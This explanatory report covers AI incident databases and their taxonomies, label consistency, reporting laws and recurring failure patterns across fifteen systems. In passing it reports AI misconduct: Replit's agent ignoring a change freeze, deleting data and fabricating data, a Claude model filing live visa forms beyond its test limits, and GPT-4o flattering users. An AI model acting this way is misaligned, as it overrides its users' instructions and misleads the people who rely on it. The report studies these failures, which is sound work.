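A *taxonomy* is a fixed set of categories for labelling incidents. The main ones answer different questions, and the AIID hosts several of them.

| Taxonomy | Question | Main fields |
|---|---|---|
| CSET AI Harm | What harm happened, and did AI cause it? | Who or what suffered harm; tangible or intangible; type of harm; whether it happened, nearly happened or might happen; sector, place and date |
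| Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) | Why did the technology fail? | The system's goal; its method; the technical cause of failure; "known" or "potential" for each label |
| MIT causal | Who or what caused it, and when? | AI, human or other; intentional, unintentional or other; before deployment, after it or other |
| MIT domain | What kind of risk is it? | One of seven domains and 24 subdomains |

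The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, designed the first of these. The AI Incident Database (AIID) page *CSETv1 Charts* lists the four elements of CSET's definition of AI harm: someone or something that experienced harm, a harm event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. Some AIID incidents do not meet this definition. *Tangible* harm is observable injury, loss or damage. *Intangible* harm, such as discrimination, is harder to observe and often depends on social norms.

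Outsiders can often tell from public records what happened in an incident but not why. GMF therefore lets annotators label a cause as "known" if the sources establish it or "potential" if it is an informed guess. Annotators also record the supporting text and their reasoning. An expert with better information can later upgrade or correct the label. The scheme fits poorly when nothing technical failed, as with a deepfake that works as intended. The five-year limit in the UK's liver score would also be hard to classify, since the software correctly carried out a questionable choice.

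Both MIT schemes come from a catalogue of possible risks, and MIT researchers now also use them to label incidents. Under the causal scheme, labellers must choose between "human" and "AI" as the cause, but many failures don't clearly belong to one or the other. For example, either label is reasonable when engineers write a bad rule and software follows it.

None of these taxonomies has been applied to every incident in the AIID. In 2024, the database held more than 750 incidents, of which 214 had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels. Percentages calculated from those labels describe only the incidents that people chose to label, which may differ from the rest.

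### How consistent the labels are

Different people can label the same incident differently. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions, examples and procedures reduced this variation in the CSET scheme but did not remove it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences. They do not give agreement scores.

It can be hard to tell from public sources whether an incident caused harm or was a near miss. In an older set of labels on the AI Incident Database's site, 41 incidents are marked "harm caused", 15 "near miss" and 44 "unclear/unknown".

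The OECD's language models apply the same instructions to every article, which removes differences between annotators but does not prevent mistakes. The methodology page gives no error rates. According to the page, the models analyse about 1,000 AI-related events a day and keep around 10, though elsewhere it gives an average of 30. If 10 of the 1,000 were real incidents or hazards, wrongly keeping 1% of the others would add about ten more entries, and about half the day's total would be wrong.

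The monitor shows an AI-generated reason for each label. In one entry, the reason generated by an OECD model is that hackers used AI agents to steal credit card data, so the harm was "materialized, not just potential". Readers can check this reasoning against the definition, but the reasoning doesn't guard against mistakes in the news article, because the models work from the same news.

### Three cases side by side

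The next table applies the published definitions to three failures. It is a worked example and does not reproduce labels from the databases.

| | Louisville's buses | Cruise collision | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Incident if the routing software counts as AI | Incident | Issue, or incident if a source documents a harmed user |
| AIAAIC | Incident | Incident | Incident |
| OECD | Incident if the software counts as AI and the disruption as a listed harm | Incident | Hazard, or incident if a source documents harm |
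| CSET harm | Happened; arguably tangible | Happened; tangible, physical health | Might have happened; mostly intangible |
| GMF goal | Plan bus routes | Drive passengers | Answer users |
| GMF method | Mathematical optimisation | Driving software using sensor data | Language model trained on reward signals |
| GMF failure | Unrealistic stop times (potential) | Failure to detect the woman under the car (known) | Too much weight on users' approval (potential) |
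| MIT causal | Human or AI, unintentional, after deployment | AI, unintentional, after deployment | AI or human, unintentional, after deployment |
| MIT domain | System failures, if it counts as AI | System failures | Human–computer interaction, or system failures |

The Cruise collision is the easiest to classify, because it has a date, an injured person and an engineering review. The GPT-4o update was just as public, but OpenAI gave no count of people harmed. Atherton and McGregor tell editors that a harmful chatbot answer is not automatically an incident, and look for consequences such as psychological injury or a user acting on the answer. One well-documented case in which a user quit a job or stopped a treatment on the flattering model's advice could therefore change the classification from issue to incident, even though the model's behaviour would be the same.

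The dispute in Louisville is about whether AI was involved at all. The district called the first day of school "the Incident", according to Prismatic Services. AlphaRoute said it had not used AI to optimise the routes, according to WHAS11's *AlphaRoute, the consulting company JCPS used, says it does not use AI*. The company had earlier promoted its mathematical models and machine learning to school districts, according to Loller and colleagues. GovTech also found a statement on the company's website that the routing system could use AI to suggest route changes. These statements are compatible, because a product can include a feature that one customer's project does not use.

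A solver does not learn from data, so whether it counts as AI depends on the definition. The AIID's definition covers abilities "commonly associated with human intelligence", such as prediction, perception and reasoning. Planning routes for hundreds of buses arguably needs reasoning, but an editor could disagree. The OECD's definition covers machines that infer from their input how to generate outputs, including recommendations and decisions, for explicit or implicit objectives. A routing solver has an explicit objective and recommends a plan, so it fits if "infer" includes mathematical search. AIAAIC avoids the problem by explicitly including algorithms and automation.

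A narrow definition that covers only software that learns from data suits someone studying how learned models fail, but not someone trying to prevent harm from automated decisions. A child waits just as long for a late bus whether or not the software learned from data. The narrow definition would also leave out failures caused by parameters entered by hand, which are often the easiest to correct.

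### What companies must report

Public databases depend on incidents becoming public, whereas reporting laws require companies to report incidents to an authority, though each law covers only certain events. The table uses Sidhu and colleagues' account of the EU and Californian laws. Its first row covers the standing order that NHTSA, the US car safety regulator, issued on automated-vehicle crashes.

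| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's crash order, as amended in June 2025 | A crash with an automated driving system in use at or shortly before impact | Five days for the most serious crashes, previously one |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Two days for infrastructure, ten for a death, 15 otherwise |
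| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control of a frontier model or from unauthorised access to its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by the model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

A *frontier model* is one of the most advanced general-purpose models, and its *weights* are the learned numbers that make it work. New York's RAISE Act has adopted California's definition. An earlier version of the act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

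Article 73 applies to systems the EU classes as high-risk. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for those systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type.

NHTSA's order required Cruise to report the collision, but the company's reports were incomplete. The woman's injuries would also meet the EU's threshold for harm, though whether such a collision must be reported there depends on the system's legal category as well.

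Most of the other failures do not meet these thresholds. Waymo's school bus violations involved no crash, so the crash order did not cover them. GPT-4o's flattery caused none of the harms on California's list. Replit's agent gave its user fabricated data, but California's clause on deception applies only when a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must also occur outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raise catastrophic risk. Louisville students missed more than a week of school, which would be hard to fit into any of the three rows. The false fraud findings in Michigan might qualify under the EU's clause on fundamental rights.

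The US federal guidance of October 2026 instead defines a control incident by whether an agent compromised its operator's limits, rather than by whether anyone was harmed. The White House's task force has demanded immediate reporting of such incidents. That could cover the visa applications that Anthropic's model filed, even though they hurt nobody, but it would not cover a bus timetabling system or a benefits system that did exactly what its operators had told it to do.

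### Checking the record against company filings

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must publish regular reports for investors. These reports could fill gaps in news coverage of AI failures if they identified most of those failures. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) tested whether they do.

One study started with 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID), dated from 2019 to 2026. It excluded those that involved private or foreign companies, no identifiable company, or a company that could not be matched with confidence. That left 307 incidents at 21 companies, with Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounting for more than three-quarters. For each incident, the study searched the company's annual, quarterly and special-event filings from the 12 months after it and recorded the most specific mention.

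| Most specific mention | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A legal consequence, such as a lawsuit or investigation | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same technology or type of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language covered both the technology and the type of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk in their filings rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. But Chincholikar and Chawla found no matching rise in the reporting of actual incidents.

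Two of the four incidents that companies specifically identified had large financial effects. Zillow took charges of about $304 million when it closed its business of buying and selling homes by algorithm, and General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise. Companies did not specifically identify any of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or harmful content, or any of the 57 involving errors by generative AI.

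A second person classified 68 of the incidents independently, which gives some of the best evidence on how consistently people apply categories to AI incidents. The two coders agreed on 85.3% of them. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so researchers often use *Cohen's kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance would produce:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

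Here kappa was 0.73, which is good overall and implies that the coders would have agreed about 46% of the time by chance. But for the legal consequences category alone, kappa was −0.02, and the second coder put all three of the first coder's cases in other categories. The published kappa implies that the coders still agreed on whether a case belonged in this category for 64 of the 68 incidents, but only because both rarely used it. A taxonomy's overall score can therefore be good while one of its rare categories is unreliable.

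Chincholikar and Chawla also read all the relevant filings for 40 incidents without a specific mention, and found that their search had missed nothing. Only 20 of the 40 came from the largest group, the 278 incidents with general language, so the check was weaker for that group. If the search had missed 14% of the group, a sample of 20 would still show no misses about one time in 20. Even at that rate, the filings would identify, or cover the legal consequences of, only about 15% of the 307 incidents.

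The study is good evidence that companies' filings to investors cannot replace an incident database. It does not show that companies broke the law, because they generally have to disclose only what matters to investors, and no general US rule required them to report AI incidents. The study also cannot measure what the AIID misses, because all its incidents came from that database. To estimate that, researchers would need to check how many failures from an independent list, such as a hospital's internal safety reports, appear in the AIID.

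Atherton and McGregor expect the gaps to be uneven. Wealthy countries, famous companies and spectacular events get more coverage, especially in English, than harm inside private organisations or through routine administration. The absence of recorded incidents is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

### The case for wider reporting

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for incident reports, including preventing repeats, finding new risks, testing safeguards and pricing insurance. Near misses are also useful for most of these purposes. In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) propose mandatory reporting that includes near misses, combined with voluntary reports and reports from the public. In December 2025 the Future Society, a nonprofit, called for a national US database of AI incidents. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking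 Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) compared the idea with the government's existing tracking of aviation incidents and medical device failures.

Waymo's school bus violations are a good argument for recording near misses. No child was hit, so a rule based on injuries would have required no reports, yet the violations revealed a fault in thousands of cars. In Austin, the school district found the violations by checking footage from cameras on its buses. Reports from the public also matter because companies' own monitoring misses some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

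The main objection is the work of writing and reading so many reports. Suppose an agency can study 500 reports a year and receives 500, all of serious incidents. If it starts requiring reports of near misses too and receives 50,000 in total, it can study only 1% of them. If it chose at random, it would study about five of the 500 serious ones. Sorting by severity would help, but early reports can misstate the severity, as Cruise's did. To limit the burden, the first report on the draft EU form covers only what went wrong and the likely cause, and a later report gives the full explanation.

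Confidentiality is another difficulty. An agent's logs can contain private conversations, and removing names does not always make them anonymous. Companies may also hide mistakes that could lead to lawsuits. Research in other safety-critical industries, cited by Chincholikar and Chawla, has found that the number of reports depends heavily on incentives and on whether people can report confidentially or without punishment. The nonprofit MITRE runs a confidential service for AI incidents, but Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* describes it as a place to report malicious acts, which leaves out ordinary failures.

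Secrecy also makes it harder for others to learn from incidents. If Columbus had reported its trouble with AlphaRoute in confidence, Louisville could not have found out about it by searching the records. An agency could publish a summary without naming the school district, but a customer deciding whether to buy the software would need the supplier's name.

When the main accounts of a failure come from people with something at stake, more reports would not settle what caused it. Louisville's auditor sells advice on bus routing, Cruise chose and paid the firms that reviewed its collision, and only OpenAI has published an account of how its reward signals went wrong. Accident investigators with legal powers to obtain records are better placed to determine the cause. The National Transportation Safety Board, for example, made public the remote assistant's wrong answer in Austin. Such investigations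 are slow, and no agency could investigate every faulty chatbot or late bus. Wider reporting could help investigators choose cases, for example by showing which failures continue after a company has said it fixed them.

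## What recurs across the cases and the records

The table compares the 15 systems covered by the nine cases. Each warning is the earliest on public record, so staff or users may have noticed a problem sooner.

| System | Objective | What it missed | First known warning, and from whom | Time to correction | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisville bus routes | Fewer buses | Realistic stop times, spare time | Transport coordinators, weeks before launch | Schools closed for over a week; buses late for months | Reworked routes, less bus service |
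| Southwest crew recovery | Crews for as many flights as possible | Where crews were | Pilots' union, over several years | 9 days | Smaller schedule, then a software fix |
| IndiGo rosters | Maximum use of crews and aircraft | Room for new rest rules | Regulator, which announced the rules in early 2024 | Unclear; fined for 68 days of breaches | Fine, reforms under supervision |
| UK liver score | Days of life gained within five years | Later years of life | Patient group, three years before launch | Still in use after eight years | Review proposes a score based on need |
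| US cost model | Accurate cost predictions | Illness that spending did not reflect | Outside researchers, 2019 | Not public | New label, tested on past records |
| Epic sepsis alarm | Early detection of sepsis | Cases doctors did not yet suspect | Outside researchers, three years after release | 4 years | Revised model |
| Michigan's MiDAS | Fraud detection | Intent, weekly wages | Claimants, through appeals | 22 months | No more automated findings; refunds |
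| HMRC travel checks | Finding claimants who had left the UK | Return journeys | HMRC's own pilot | About 3 months for a first fix | Employment check restored, payments continue during enquiries |
| 2010 sell program | Sales equal to 9% of recent volume | Price, shortage of buyers | Exchange's automatic halt | Minutes | Trading pauses, later price bands |
| Facebook feed | Predicted interactions | Whether people were pleased or angry | Staff, soon after the change | 3 years | No weight for angry reactions |
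| GPT-4o update | Reward that included users' approval | Flattery | OpenAI's testers, before release | Under a week | Rollback |
| Cruise robotaxi | Leaving the traffic lane after a crash | Woman under the car | Remote staff, almost at once | 3 weeks to suspension, then a recall | Software change |
| Waymo robotaxis | Driving without blocking buses | Duty to stay still | Atlanta incident; Austin's schools then found more | 2 months to an update; violations continued | Software update |
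| Replit agent | Building the user's program | Freeze on changes | The user, after the deletion | Unclear | Data restored, separate databases |
| Claude's visa forms | Completing a practice form | Difference between practice and live sites | Anthropic, four months after the first filing | Over 4 months | No live web access in internal tests |

The first known warning came from insiders for seven of the systems, from outsiders for another seven, and from an automatic safeguard only in the 2010 crash.

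All 15 systems are known because they failed and somebody documented the failure. Comparing them cannot show how often thin margins or ignored warnings lead to failure, because the comparison leaves out systems that had these problems and ran well. It can show that a cause thought to be present in every failure is absent from some.

### Five patterns and their exceptions

A system has a **wrong target** if it would still go wrong with perfect information, as the cost model and the liver score would. By this test, Facebook's feed, GPT-4o's approval signal, the 2010 sell program and MiDAS also had wrong targets. Southwest's crew solver, Epic's alarm, HMRC's checks and Cruise's car had sensible goals, and perfect information would have fixed most of what went wrong with them. Louisville's bus plan is in between, because accurate stop times would have made the buses more punctual, but a plan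 judged on the number of buses could still have given children very long rides.

**Wrong or missing facts** are harder to test for, since almost any failure can be described as missing information. A stricter test is whether correcting a specific input would have changed the result. It would have in Louisville, at Southwest, in both benefits systems and in the Cruise collision. It would not have helped the sell program, which had accurate figures for trading volume; the cost model, which predicted costs well; or IndiGo, which knew the new rest rules long before they took effect.

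**Loss of spare capacity** matters in the transport and market cases but explains little elsewhere. Louisville had too few buses for the work, IndiGo had too few pilots, and the E-mini market had too few buyers for the sell orders. Southwest had enough pilots, but its schedulers could not keep up with the changes. Spare staff would not have changed the liver ranking or Facebook's weights. HMRC partly fits the pattern, because it dropped its employment check when experienced staff were unavailable.

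**Interaction** contributed to failures in two ways. Outsiders reacted to Facebook's ranking and to the sell program in ways that made things worse. At Southwest, Waymo and OpenAI, parts or changes that had worked acceptably alone caused trouble when combined. Interaction isn't needed to explain the problems with the liver score's time limit, the cost model or MiDAS, which a careful tester could have found by examining each one alone.

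**Bypassed safeguards or warnings** appear in more cases than any other pattern. Louisville's leaders went ahead although they had a list of schools where they expected late buses, HMRC removed a check that its pilot had shown to be useful, and OpenAI overruled its testers. Replit's agent made changes despite a typed instruction not to. The cost model is an exception, since no earlier warning about it is on record. Hospitals that bought Epic's alarm had few independent results that could have warned them, and the exchange's safeguard worked in the 2010 crash.

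This last pattern looks stronger in hindsight than it is, because investigators search for warnings after a failure and rarely after a success. Suppose staff object to 8 of 10 projects that later fail, and to 45 of 90 that succeed. Objections precede 80% of the failures, but only 8 of the 53 projects with objections fail (15%), compared with 2 of the 47 without (4%). In this example, an objection is a good reason to look harder at a project, but a manager who cancelled every project that drew one would cancel mostly good ones.

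The correction times are easier to explain than the causes. Faults lasted for years in Facebook's feed, Epic's alarm and the liver score, where they were visible mainly to someone comparing large numbers of people. Louisville does not fit this pattern. Everyone could see the late buses on the first day, but the district could not go back to its old routes.

### What the incident totals can show

People have labelled only part of the AIID by hand, but a language-model pipeline has now classified every incident in it for the MIT AI Risk Repository. In the repository's latest figures, about half of the incidents are intentional and only 2% happened before deployment. One would expect few pre-deployment incidents in a database of public harms, and the 2% is based on when the harm happened rather than when the fault arose.

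The label closest to the failures in the 15 systems is "lack of capability or robustness". In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, it covers the overwhelming majority of incidents in the wider category of system safety, failures and limitations. The repository's *Risk Classification Overview*, an older snapshot, places 22% of incidents in that wider category and 35% under malicious actors. The AI Incident Database lists 253 incidents under the narrower label.

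The share of incidents with this label fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share involving fraud and scams rose. The number of failures may not have fallen, because the total grew. The AIID recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, then 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026). If capability failures had risen from 70 to 80 between 2024 and 2025, their share would still have dropped from 30% to 22%. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, and each new deepfake scam lowers the share of other kinds of incident.

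The totals also depend on what the editors look for. Atherton counted 108 additions to the AIID in the three months to January 2026 and 148 for May to July. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, because reports of manipulated election videos led him to search its local press and then work backwards in time. He warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that totals for past years change too. The OECD's automated monitor found 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AIID recorded in all of 2025.

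Even a complete count would not be a failure rate. A yearly total is roughly the product of three numbers:

*recorded failures = uses × failures per use × share of failures recorded*

The AI Incident Database's total rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025. If the use of AI doubled and the share of failures recorded stayed the same, failures per use would have fallen by about 22%. If use grew by a quarter and the share recorded halved, failures per use would have risen to about two and a half times their earlier level. Nobody has measured use or the share of failures recorded across all AI systems, so the total doesn't show whether failures per use rose or fell. Robotaxis are unusual in having a good measure of use, miles driven, so researchers can compare their crash rates with those of human drivers.

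Comparing incidents with news coverage does not solve the problem. The OECD says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but a surge in stories about AI companies' share prices would also lower that share. Atherton told TIME that all the world's reporting is "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI. In the same article, Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT, said trends are very hard to see because the database groups together technologies as different as chatbots and autonomous vehicles.

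### Failures inside working systems

Companies' internal records include many failures that never reach the news. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) studied 150 incidents in systems with at least two interacting AI components. A typical system searches a store of documents, passes the results to a language model and lets the model call other software. Of the 150 incidents, 97 came from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from unnamed companies. Each had a documented cause and had either affected users or triggered a call to the engineers on duty.

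| Where the failure began | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 (25%) | Search index no longer matches the system's queries |
| Generation | 31 (21%) | Model invents an answer from irrelevant documents |
| Tools | 29 (19%) | One slow service holds up all the others |
| Orchestration | 28 (19%) | Endless retries, which cost $2,400 over one weekend |
| Integration | 24 (16%) | One component misreads another's data format |

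In 51% of the incidents, the system kept running and passed its health checks while producing wrong results. These silent failures took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. At one company, a scheduled job switched to a new model for converting documents into the numbers used in search, but the old model still converted the queries. The search tool kept returning documents, most of them irrelevant, and the language model turned them into fluent answers. Nobody investigated until a user complained nine days later.

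Two researchers classified the incidents and reached high agreement (a kappa of 0.84), but only after two rounds of reconciling their differences. The open-source cases are skewed towards two popular toolkits, and the company cases come from a small number of organisations. Paul and Nandy report that a threshold of 0.85 changed to 0.85000000000000001 in transit and then failed an equality test, but this is doubtful as described because the two values are identical in the standard number format of both programming languages involved. The sample is better evidence that silent failures where components connect are a serious problem than it is for the exact percentages.

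Microsoft's records show a similar pattern on a much larger scale. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined incidents at the company between June 2020 and February 2024.

| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people, not monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
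| Average time to mitigate (Microsoft's undisclosed unit) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Monitors for generative AI services raised more false alarms than those for other services and missed more incidents, which people then had to find. This was partly because many of the services were new and engineers had adapted their monitors from other kinds of service. A monitor can count failed requests more easily than it can detect bad answers. Of the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues studied in detail, 14.5% involved invalid output, such as gibberish from a faulty chip.

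The 38.3% shows that a company relying on monitors alone would have learned of many incidents late or never. It is not the share of failures that monitors miss, because someone may report a problem minutes before a monitor would have caught it, and failures that neither people nor monitors notice are not in the data.

### What organisations do afterwards

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, studied responses to failures using one news article for each of 9,705 entries in the AIID, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's monitor. They had a language model extract any action that followed the incident, and it found at least one in about 71% of the articles. They then extended an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk to cover these actions. The expanded list has eight categories and 32 subcategories.

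The most common response was an investigation, which appeared in about a third of the 6,893 classified entries. Legal or regulatory action appeared in 34% to 45% of entries, depending on the database, and restrictions on the system or its use in 20% to 25%. Denial or avoidance appeared in about 4%. The true share is probably higher, because a company that stays silent seldom prompts an article. The definition also excludes companies that dispute criticism while making corrections.

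Two people independently labelled 300 entries and agreed well overall, with a kappa of 0.76. The extraction step was less reliable. Another language model compared a sample of 375 extracted statements with the articles and rated 87% of them as faithful.

Lawsuits and fines also get more news coverage than engineering work, which may matter more. OpenAI's rollback was public, but a change to a hospital's alert threshold would probably not be. Popchanovska and colleagues stress that their catalogue does not establish whether organisations carried out the actions they promised or whether those actions worked. The number of announced investigations therefore does not show how many repeat failures they prevented.

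### A placement tool that managers could overrule

Microsoft's software for arranging its data centres is a useful contrast, because its developers expected the first version to be wrong. *Online Rack Placement in Large-Scale Data Centers* (Baxi, Cummings and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, a solver that suggests where to install new racks of servers. Installed racks stay put, so a poor choice can leave electrical capacity where no later rack can use it. The solver tries to fit in as much equipment as possible within limits on space, power and cooling, while leaving enough reserve for the other main power units to cope if any one of them fails.

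Microsoft began with a three-month pilot in 13 data centres at the end of 2021. Managers could accept or reject each suggestion before anyone installed the rack. Their feedback revealed that the tool lacked some constraints, because its data omitted some unavailable rooms, some rows already reserved for other equipment, and special restrictions on some requests. The team then added a form for managers to explain each rejection, and launched the tool across the company in March 2022.

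In April 2023 managers accepted only 35% of the tool's suggestions, and their rejections provided data about what the model lacked. The developers added preferences that engineering groups had expressed and support for another type of data centre, and by July managers were accepting more than 60%.

Baxi and colleagues compared 49 data centres over 11 months and found that stranded power grew more slowly where managers accepted more suggestions. The difference between accepting none and accepting all was about three percentage points of a centre's power capacity. A second method, which compared similar centres with high and low acceptance, gave an estimate of one to two points. Microsoft did not assign acceptance at random, so managers may have accepted more suggestions in centres that suited the model, and those centres might have stranded less power anyway.

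The rise in acceptance also has two possible explanations, since the suggestions could have improved or managers could have stopped checking them. The fall in rejections for the reason the developers had just addressed favours the first explanation.

### Safeguards with evidence behind them

Evidence about safeguards is thin, partly because few near misses are on record. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries routinely track near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

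There is good evidence that **pilots** find missing constraints and bad data, provided the full system works the same way as the pilot. HMRC's full system worked differently from its pilot. A pilot must also measure the possible harm. OpenAI's test on a small group of users measured approval, and flattering responses scored well. Louisville cancelled the partial change to start times that could have served as its pilot.

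**External validation** has the strongest record for learned scores. It exposed the weakness of Epic's first sepsis alarm and later confirmed that the revised model was better. But the first published test came after hundreds of hospitals had adopted the alarm. Validators can also repeat a developer's mistake. The American cost model might well have performed well if tested against costs at other hospitals, and researchers found its bias only because they compared its scores with patients' health.

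The evidence for **automatic pauses** is weaker. E-mini prices steadied as soon as the five-second halt ended, but that is a single event and may have another explanation. Engineers use a similar device called a circuit breaker, which stops sending work to a component after repeated errors. When Paul and Nandy introduced faults into a test system with six components, circuit breakers reduced the average number of components a failure reached from 3.8 to 0.4. Checks on output quality caught 73% of the silent failures. However, the researchers drew the faults from their own list of failure types and tested only one system, which served no real users.

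**Rollback** is quick when the old version still works. It ended GPT-4o's flattery in about a day and could restore Replit's deleted data. Chen and colleagues studied serious incidents at Microsoft. Code bugs caused 21.5% of them, but engineers changed the code in only 7.6% and used rollback in 15.2%. They often restored the service before repairing the fault. Rollback does not reverse harm already done to people, such as injuries or weeks without income.

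### Where human review failed

A human veto worked at Microsoft under favourable conditions. The managers knew their buildings, saw each suggestion before it took effect and could refuse it without proving the software wrong. Most human reviewers in the other cases lacked at least one of these advantages.

Michigan's investigators had to apply the same rules as MiDAS, and HMRC's staff no longer had to check employment records before suspending payments. In Louisville, the coordinators and principals understood the routes very well, but saw them too late and had no authority to stop the launch.

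Reviewers who have the necessary knowledge and authority can still fail if they face too many decisions. Staff at one large health system left most of the Epic alarm's alerts unacknowledged. A reviewer can also be wrong, as Waymo's remote assistant was about a school bus's signals.

Having a reviewer is therefore weak evidence of safety, and so is a high acceptance rate. Organisations could test their reviewers by mixing suggestions they know are bad into the normal flow and counting how many are rejected, without carrying out any that are approved. A rising acceptance rate at Microsoft would be reassuring if managers caught 95 of 100 planted errors, but worrying if they caught 40.
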